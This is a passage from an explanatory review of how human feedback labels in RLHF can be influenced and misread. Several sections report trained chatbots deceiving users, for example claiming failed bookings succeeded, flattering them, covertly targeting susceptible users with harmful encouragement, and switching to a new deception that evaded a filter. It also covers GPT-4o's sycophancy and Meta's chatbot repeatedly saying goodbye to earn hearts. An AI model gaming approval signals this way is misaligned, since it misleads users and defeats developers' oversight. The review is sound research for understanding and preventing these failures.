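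| Chatbot that learns a user's preferences first and then trains on long simulated conversations | The user, before those conversations | Initial reward |

Carroll and colleagues present these matches as informal. Each one depends on what counts as a step, whether giving feedback changes the person who gives it, and whether that person is judging their own interaction. For example, standard RLHF on language models resembles the final reward objective if each token counts as a step, but a one-step objective if each reply counts as a step.

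For RLHF to match final reward, annotators must also judge complete trajectories. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, annotators saw only short clips, so they never judged an episode from its end. Similarly, inverse reinforcement learning matches initial reward only if giving demonstrations doesn't change the demonstrator.

*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes TAMER as a method in which a human teacher observes an agent and evaluates its behaviour in real time. The agent learns to predict these evaluations, which resemble real-time reward. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that the agent picks the action with the highest predicted evaluation at each step. It does not plan further ahead, because the method assumes that the teacher has already taken long-term effects into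 account.

According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later variant, VI-TAMER, does seek the largest accumulated human reward, with the discount factor $\gamma$ set close to 1. Suppose we gave both versions Bob's own real-time ratings. Under the original rule, the agent would leave natural Bob alone, because 10 is more than −100. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no final step, VI-TAMER's objective would give $-100+900=800$ for showing conspiracy theories at every step and 100 for inaction, so its best policy would convert him. Both versions receive labels at the same time, but only VI-TAMER maximises the sum in the real-time objective.

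### Influencing whoever supplies the label

In the Bob example, the system can change the same person who rates it. Carroll and colleagues call this first-person feedback. TAMER's teachers and most RLHF annotators give third-person feedback, meaning they judge behaviour that doesn't involve them or conversations that somebody else had.

Suppose an outside annotator shares natural Bob's views and reads records of what the system showed him. The annotator gives −100 to every conspiracy theory and 10 to every inaction, whatever Bob has come to believe. Converting Bob now reduces the system's reward at any horizon. But the system has an incentive to influence the annotator instead, because it earns more reward if it can phrase its output so that the annotator rates it more highly than they otherwise would.

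Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one way to understand flattery and deception in language models. An annotator judges a reply after reading it, in the cognitive state that the reply has produced. Unless developers take special measures, training can reward anything that makes the annotator choose the current reply, including flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. The model needs no information about who the annotator is, since reinforcement learning can find whatever raises ratings on average. This interpretation assumes that annotators begin every reply in the same cognitive state, so that one reply doesn't affect how they judge the next.

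A system may influence annotators by influencing users. If annotators give higher ratings to conversations in which the user seems satisfied, the system gets more reward by making users seem satisfied. Carroll and colleagues leave the details of this connection to future work. When users give the feedback themselves, the connection is direct, and the system can adapt its influence to each user. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes such an experiment, in which a chatbot was trained to get a thumbs-up from users.

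People's judgements also change for reasons unrelated to the system they are judging. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral feedback varies over time and which version an AI system should follow. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which alignment should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which we might want to ignore. Someone's later decisions are a better guide if they reflect more careful thought, but the earlier ones may be better if the person has stopped considering all the information. Developers need to know what caused the change, because they can't tell which labels to trust from the dates alone.

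The case for later labels is strongest when the person learns how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) considers chatbots that advise customers and learn from their immediate satisfaction. This feedback depends on what customers predict will happen, so it can reward a chatbot for manipulating their predictions. *RLHS* instead proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which the customer makes a decision, sees a simulated outcome and only then gives feedback.

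For example, a shopper wants a laptop whose battery lasts all day. The chatbot can falsely say the laptop in stock does this, or admit that its battery lasts only four hours and suggest looking elsewhere. Immediately after the conversation, the shopper might rate the false answer 5 and the honest one 2. After a week with the laptop they would rate the false answer 1, and after a week with a better one they would rate the honest answer 4. Waiting reverses the chatbot's incentive because the shopper now knows how long the battery lasts. But if the chatbot had persuaded the shopper that battery life doesn't matter, they might still rate the false answer 5 after a week.

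## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' approval

The shopper in the laptop example approved of a false answer because they wanted to hear it. If developers train a chatbot on users' approval during conversations, the best policy is the one that gets the most approval. That policy might give better answers, but it might also flatter users, deceive them, or change them so that they approve more readily.

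Ratings alone don't show which of these has happened. Suppose a developer randomly gives some users an old chatbot and others a new one. After a month, 50% of ratings are positive for the old chatbot and 60% for the new one. The new chatbot may be giving replies that people already liked, or it may have changed what they like. To find out, the developer could ask both groups to rate the same mixture of replies:

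| What the new chatbot did | Who is rating | Approval of the old chatbot's replies | Approval of the new chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave people what they already liked | Users of the old chatbot | 50% | 60% |
| Gave people what they already liked | Users of the new chatbot | 50% | 60% |
| Changed what people like | Users of the old chatbot | 50% | 50% |
| Changed what people like | Users of the new chatbot | 40% | 60% |

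An ordinary trial has each group rate only its own chatbot, so it gives 50% and 60% either way.

The prediction would fail if training on users' approval produced no more flattery or deception than training on outsiders' labels, or if users still endorsed the higher-rated replies once they knew the consequences. To show that a chatbot changes its users, researchers would also need evidence that those users came to think or rate differently from similar people who never used it.

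### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the thumbs-up experiment mentioned earlier, with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta. In each round, another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that doesn't need paired comparisons, then made the chatbot more likely to reply as it had in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the thumbs-down ones.

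The conversations covered four kinds of task and were only one or two turns long.

| Task | What raised the simulated user's ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to gambling | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
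| Advice on a risky action | Having taken the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the action |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well, apart from giving some risky advice and often agreeing with users' political views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

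In these runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation shows why the objective favours such targeting. Suppose a susceptible user rates encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. If the chatbot thinks a user is susceptible with probability $p$, encouragement has the higher expected rating when

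$$9p+2(1-p) > 5p+7(1-p),$$

which means $p > 5/9$, or about 56%. With 2% of users susceptible, a chatbot that knows nothing about a user should give sound advice. But if the user makes a remark that is more than about 61 times as common among susceptible people, encouragement becomes the better choice. Perfect targeting would raise the average rating across all users only from 6.96 to 7.04, so the developer could easily miss it.

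The notes described the susceptible users as gullible, which might have made them too easy to identify. Williams and colleagues removed this clue in further runs with equal numbers of both types of user. When the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. When both types began with identical messages, the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

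Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy task, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from one kind of deception to another. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead raised doubts about whether the user should go at all. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions counted hiding an error from the user as deception.

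These results are strong evidence about what the objective rewards but weaker evidence about real people, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a risky action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result matters if even a few real users give such feedback.

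### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally tested the prediction on real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

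The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI trains on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings have a weight of 0.1, the flattering reply scores 0.6 points lower overall. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation.

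OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. None of its offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, tracked sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same feedback that had helped cause the problem.

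OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This fits the prediction, but the episode was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own might have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

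### Training on heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison from Meta, using the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the probability of a heart, then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' labels. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

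| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful but not longer, and safety scores also fell somewhat.

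Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. As a result, the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't asked to leave. The policy exploited when people give approval, which is different from flattering them or changing their views.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week. This correlation doesn't show that training for more hearts makes people stay, let alone that it benefits them. The falling helpfulness score is better evidence for the prediction, because it means that training on users' reactions moved the model away from what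 annotators judged helpful.

In earlier work, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a chatbot trained on users' votes received no more upvotes than chatbots trained on other signals, because people voted too rarely. Rewarding positive sentiment in users' messages led to better conversations. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) likewise took its labels from what users did next, such as replying happily or leaving. If the approval signal is too sparse for the optimiser to use, a model may not learn to flatter even when its objective favours flattery.

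### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has data on which conversations its users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, where the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, or the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to it. For example, the chatbot might agree that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing only the user's side, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

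A classifier built on Claude examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for false beliefs in only 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300. The most common cause was a chatbot validating what the user already believed. Anthropic's summary of the research stresses that users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and seldom objected to them.

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements, but it was still above average when the user had apparently adopted false beliefs.

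The reversal is less striking than it looks, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and users who express regret are likely to give low ratings. The exception for false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that collecting labels later wouldn't help if the user still believes the chatbot.

These figures show which replies users rate highly, but not how training on those ratings changes a model. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. To approximate the effect of training, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model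 to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large groups. The share of selected replies that were disempowering changed little as the groups grew.

Users favoured these conversations in their thumbs ratings, while the standard reward model was roughly neutral. The comparison is loose, since one result comes from real conversations and the other from artificial prompts. Still, it suggests that the source of the label matters. A neutral reward model also would not train a chatbot to avoid such replies.

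### Flattery as an effect of labelling

A simpler explanation for much of this is that people like agreement and their labels reflect that. A slight preference for agreement among paid annotators is enough, so the labels don't have to come from users and nobody's preferences have to change.

Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and annotators prefer the agreeing reply 57% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of about 0.3. If the starting model gives both replies equal probability, the best policy under RLHF's standard objective favours the agreeing reply by odds of $e^{0.3/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, these odds are about 20 to 1, so the chatbot agrees 95% of the time, even though annotators still prefer the agreeing reply only 57% of the time.

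Carroll and colleagues' interpretation is that a reply influences the annotator who reads it. This predicts the same ratings as a fixed taste would. If reply $y$ puts the annotator in cognitive state $\theta(y)$, the rating is $R_{\theta(y)}(y)$, which depends only on $y$, so a fixed taste $\tilde R(y)$ could have produced it. Ratings given straight after single replies therefore can't separate the two interpretations, however many are collected. That requires measuring something else about the person, such as their beliefs or how they rate the same replies after different experiences.

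Most of the evidence above doesn't include such a measurement. OpenAI and Meta compared users' responses to different models, as in the ordinary trial with the old and new chatbots. The simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues had fixed instructions for rating, so the chatbot couldn't change their standards. It could still change what they believed about a booking, or whether they took a risky action, and both affected their later ratings. Carroll and colleagues' broad definition of a cognitive state covers such changes. But Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming*, which exploits flaws in how people give feedback, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to preferences or values.

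The conversations in which Claude's users adopted conspiracy theories suggest that some people's beliefs did change, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have adopted them anyway. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues cite, is better evidence that flattery can affect more than the rating. It studied real conflicts between people and found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to repair the relationship. So a chatbot that learns to flatter because of a labelling bias could still change its users, even though that change didn't contribute to its reward.

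### How far a chatbot can change someone's opinion

Persuasion experiments do measure people's opinions, but their chatbots were instructed to persuade and had not learned to do so from approval. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

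Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

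Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people more than world championship debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

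*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shifted opinions when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversations. Agreement may also affect political views less than expected. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that chatbots told to strengthen people's existing views failed to do so, while conversations with AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. These findings don't rule out stronger effects on the users in Anthropic's data, who kept returning for confirmation of beliefs about their own lives.

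The results from Velez and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when changing users' minds would raise approval more than agreeing with them. Suppose users approve of 60% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that argue, and that anyone the chatbot wins over approves of 80% from then on. Arguing lowers approval by 10 points in each conversation. If eight weeks of covert argument win over 1 user in 100, average approval then rises by 0.2 points per conversation, so it takes 50 later conversations to make up for each one spent arguing. If one open conversation wins over 21 in 100, the gain is 4.2 points and the loss is recovered by the third later conversation, or by about the sixth if only 40% of the effect lasts. Agreement raises approval immediately, so training would favour persuasion only if it also counted the ratings from those later conversations.

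## Whether a comparison measures reward collected or quality of decisions

A label can be ambiguous even if nothing has influenced the annotator. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car swerving away from a wall with only a scrape. The only damage occurs in the second clip, but most people would probably prefer it because the car was driven better. RLHF usually scores a clip by adding up the reward within it, so it predicts the opposite choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that people judge how good the decisions were.

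### Partial return and regret

Let a clip $\tau$ contain $L$ steps, from state $s_0$ to state $s_L$. Its *partial return* is the reward collected within it:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

*Regret* measures how far the clip fell short of the best available decisions. It uses $V^*(s)$, the highest expected reward obtainable from state $s$ until the task ends. If actions have certain outcomes,

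$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_0)-\big(G(\tau)+V^*(s_L)\big).$$

The bracket adds the reward collected in the clip to the maximum reward still obtainable afterwards. Either partial return or regret can go into the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))$ if people judge by partial return, and $\sigma(\text{regret}(\tau_2)-\text{regret}(\tau_1))$ if they judge by regret.

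For example, a delivery van drives along a row of squares, and its destination is four squares to the right. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the destination, which earns 50 points and ends the task. The square to the left of the start has a coin that adds 1 point each time the van enters. The best total from the start is 47, from three moves at −1 and a final move worth 50.

| Clip | Partial return | Most still obtainable | Sum | Regret |
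|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the van moves left twice, over the coin and past it | −1 | 46 | 45 | 2 |
| B: the van moves right twice | −2 | 49 | 47 | 0 |

Annotators who judge by partial return prefer clip A 73% of the time, and those who judge by regret prefer clip B 88% of the time.

If luck affects the outcome, regret has to be measured from the decision, not its result. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best decisions afterwards. The *optimal advantage* is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is then the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and pays 100 with a probability of 1%. Buying it loses 1 point on average, so its regret is 1 whether or not it wins, but the partial return of a winning clip is 98.

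The two accounts agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and chance doesn't affect the outcome. Comparing whole trajectories therefore removes much of the ambiguity. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories, but notes that this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

### Which account predicts people's choices

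Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on a larger delivery task, a 10×10 grid with coins, roadblocks, expensive brick roads and sheep. Hitting a sheep lost 50 points and ended the task. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them the rewards as dollar amounts, and let them drive the delivery van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

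All the participants had learned the same reward function, so the researchers could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted the choices better. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss, which correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret did better, but neither measure predicted individual choices well.

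Stronger evidence against partial return comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. In these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. If only the reward within a clip mattered, their choices wouldn't depend on where the van started or finished.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the comparisons under each assumption and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 or more comparisons, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving. With about 20 to 90, regret led to it more often than partial return. Partial return performed this well only because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

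Regret also did better in 100 randomly generated grids with simulated annotators. Each method there learned from labels that followed its own assumption, so regret's advantage doesn't come only from describing people more accurately. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify the best policies, even if annotators never make mistakes. Clips that contain only best actions have zero regret, so no other clip beats them, and together they show which actions are best in each state.

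Partial return has no such guarantee. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change comparisons between equally long clips. If the van earned 1 point for each ordinary move instead of losing 1, it would do best to avoid its destination and drive forever. Annotators who judged by partial return would still give the same labels, while those who judged by regret would give different ones because different decisions would now be best.

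The regret account assumes that people can recognise the best decisions, which is less likely in tasks they don't understand. Learning from regret also requires more computation, because $V^*$ changes whenever the estimated reward does. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing methods still assume partial return. *SP3O* proposes an account between partial return and regret, in which people also consider the value of the last state and action in a clip.

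### When a method mistakes advantage for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return. Both accounts give the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

$$\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t} g(\tau_{1,t})-\sum_{t} g(\tau_{2,t})\right),$$

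where $g$ gives a score to each step. If people judge by partial return, $g$ is the reward $r$. If they judge by regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage $A^*$. Training looks for whichever $g$ fits the labels, so with regret-based labels the "reward model" is really an estimate of $A^*$. The developer then trains a policy to maximise the sum of these scores.

With exact advantages, this mistake doesn't change the best policy. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0. A policy can reach that total only by choosing a best action at every step, which also makes it optimal under the true reward.

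The learned rewards of the vacuum robot in the first section made it worthwhile to dump dirt and clean it up again. Suppose instead that annotators want the floor to be clean at the end of each step and judge by regret. Picking up dirt and idling on a clean floor are each the best available decision, so each scores 0, while dumping scores −1. Cleaning once and then idling for two steps totals 0, and cleaning, dumping and cleaning again totals −1, so the robot has no reason to dump.

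Using advantages as the reward can even make training easier. Potential shaping turns the true reward into advantages if each state's credit is $V^*$ and we average over the possible next states. An action's immediate score then includes its long-term consequences. In simulations, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true reward. But reinforcement learning isn't needed here, since the system could choose the highest-scoring action in each state.

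Errors in the estimated advantages can cause problems, especially if the best action's score isn't 0 in every state. Suppose training adds 0.6 to every score in the van example. Comparisons of equally long clips can't detect this shift. Driving onto the coin has a true advantage of −1 and driving back has one of 0, so the round trip now scores $-1+0+2\times0.6=0.2$. A policy that maximises the sum of scores can repeat this trip forever and never deliver anything. The van still drives straight to the destination if its policy chooses the highest-scoring move in each square, because the extra 0.6 applies to every move.

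Knox and colleagues predicted which of these two ways of using the scores would work better from the total score of each loop, a route that returns to its starting square. Maximising the sum produces a policy that never finishes if any loop has a positive total, and one that finishes if every loop has a negative total, even in tasks where carrying on would be better. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those 75.

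The problem shrinks if some clips continue after the task has ended, with each extra step scoring 0. An added constant can then be detected from comparisons, and in the simulations these clips moved the best action's score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues think their analysis may explain why methods that assume partial return work so well despite describing people poorly. But they warn against relying on this, because the errors often still create a bias towards finishing or not finishing the task.

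Learned advantages also depend on the environment in which people made the comparisons. If a road closes, a reward for deliveries is still correct, but advantages learned before the closure may favour a route that no longer leads to the destination.

### RLHF on language models as learning advantages

Standard RLHF on language models maximises the score of each reply separately. This is hard to justify in long conversations if the score is a reward, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that ignoring later turns makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the annotator has already taken them into account.

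For example, a user asks for a holiday plan without mentioning a budget. The chatbot can guess, which earns 4 points now and at most 2 later, or ask about the budget, which earns 0 now and 9 later. An annotator who judges by partial return counts only the points earned now and prefers the guess by 4, while one who judges by regret also counts the later points and prefers the question by 3, because it totals 9 and the guess totals 6. A chatbot trained to maximise the second annotator's scores one reply at a time would do what is best for the whole conversation.

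The training code is the same under both accounts, but the implicit objective depends on how annotators judge. If they judge by regret, the objective is the reward of the whole conversation, as far as they can foresee it. Knox and colleagues offer this as a more coherent interpretation of existing methods. They don't test whether language-model annotators judge by regret, and comparisons of single replies can't be used to find out, because the same scores $g$ fit the labels under both accounts.

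### Judgements that mix goals with beliefs

Regret depends on what would have been best, and annotators can be wrong about that. Suppose an annotator believes the van's row of squares wraps around, so a van that drives off the left end reappears at the destination on the right. Clip A ends at the left end, so the annotator thinks the van is one move from earning 50 points. They give clip A a total of $-1+50=49$ and clip B a total of $-2+49=47$, and usually prefer A.

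A learner that assumes this preference correctly judges regret will infer that the annotator values something at the left end of the row, while one that assumes partial return will treat the annotator's mistaken advantages as rewards. In both cases the van can drive to the left end and push against the wall, although the annotator only wanted a delivery.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge by *bootstrapped return*:

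$$B(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_L).$$

Here $V$ is the person's estimate of the reward that will follow the clip, and it may be wrong. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ together, so it can attribute the preference for clip A to a high $V$ at the left end, without adding a reward there. Two clips that end in the same state have the same $V(s_L)$, so a comparison between them depends only on $r$.

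They prove that this separates goals from beliefs under three conditions. Some reward function must express the person's preferences over entire futures. The person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must also believe that a clip has only temporary effects on what happens later, which excludes mistakes they consider irreversible. Under these conditions, in any pair of $r$ and $V$ that fits all the person's preferences between clips, $r$ ranks entire futures as the person does.

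In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5×5 grid, but one of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a large number for such a small grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that ended in the same square made learning faster.

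The table shows when Marklund and Van Roy expect unlimited data to yield a reward function that matches the person's goals, assuming the learner itself knows how the environment works.

| What people judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
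| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption here because it includes partial return as the case where $V$ is zero everywhere. It still fails if people judge by regret and have false beliefs.

An agent that mistakes a means for a goal can perform badly. A chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because capturing the queen helps them win. An agent that treats the capture itself as rewarding might pursue it even when that makes winning less likely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which mixing means and ends even slightly in the reward function leads to very poor results under the true reward.

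### Changing how annotators judge

Developers can also try to make annotators judge the way their method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the delivery task. All participants learned the true reward function, and the researchers changed only how participants turned it into labels. Each experiment had one group steered towards partial return, one steered towards regret and a control group.

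They tried three kinds of change:

- **Information:** participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while comparing. This isn't possible in practice, because the developer would already need to know the reward function.
- **Training:** participants learned to calculate the van's "score so far" (partial return) or its "biggest possible final score" (which ranks clips from the same start by regret). They practised with feedback before giving their labels.
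- **Wording:** the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the clip favoured by each account, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that account.

| Change | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
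|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Information and training in the same task worked for both accounts. In the new task, where participants judged the route of a spaceship under different rewards, only training in partial return still worked. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. There was also less room for improvement because the control group's labels already matched regret fairly well.

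Changing the wording raised the match with partial return by about 10 percentage points but had no clear effect on the match with regret. This evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the tests treated each group's more than 400 labels as separate observations, although only nine people gave them. The researchers had also excluded the data of 33 of the 60 participants, mostly for poor understanding of the task.

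In another experiment, the van could enter tunnels that took it to a random exit, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the reward in the clip and where the van ended up, including any luck. The question didn't make labels fit that account significantly better, but it did make them fit regret better. Even experts on these models couldn't reliably predict how a question would affect the labels.

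Steering annotators usually improved the learned reward functions too. The main exception was training annotators in partial return. Their labels fit partial return well, but the reward functions learned from them often led to poor driving. Few of the clips ended early, so the labels gave little information about whether finishing the task was worthwhile. Adding 50 simulated comparisons between clips that reached the destination and clips that didn't finish led to near-optimal driving more often.

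### Whether one account is the true one

The control groups give some support to the idea that people naturally judge by regret. Their labels matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments in the table. People trained to use regret in the original task also agreed with the rule more, averaging 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those trained to use partial return. But all these groups worked on simple grid tasks with a reward function the researchers had taught them.

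There is also no neutral way to ask people for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the wording of instructions among the choices every developer must make, and finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a 100-point scale. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. Average ratings differed by 17.7 points across the pairs, though the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would be used to train an AI system.

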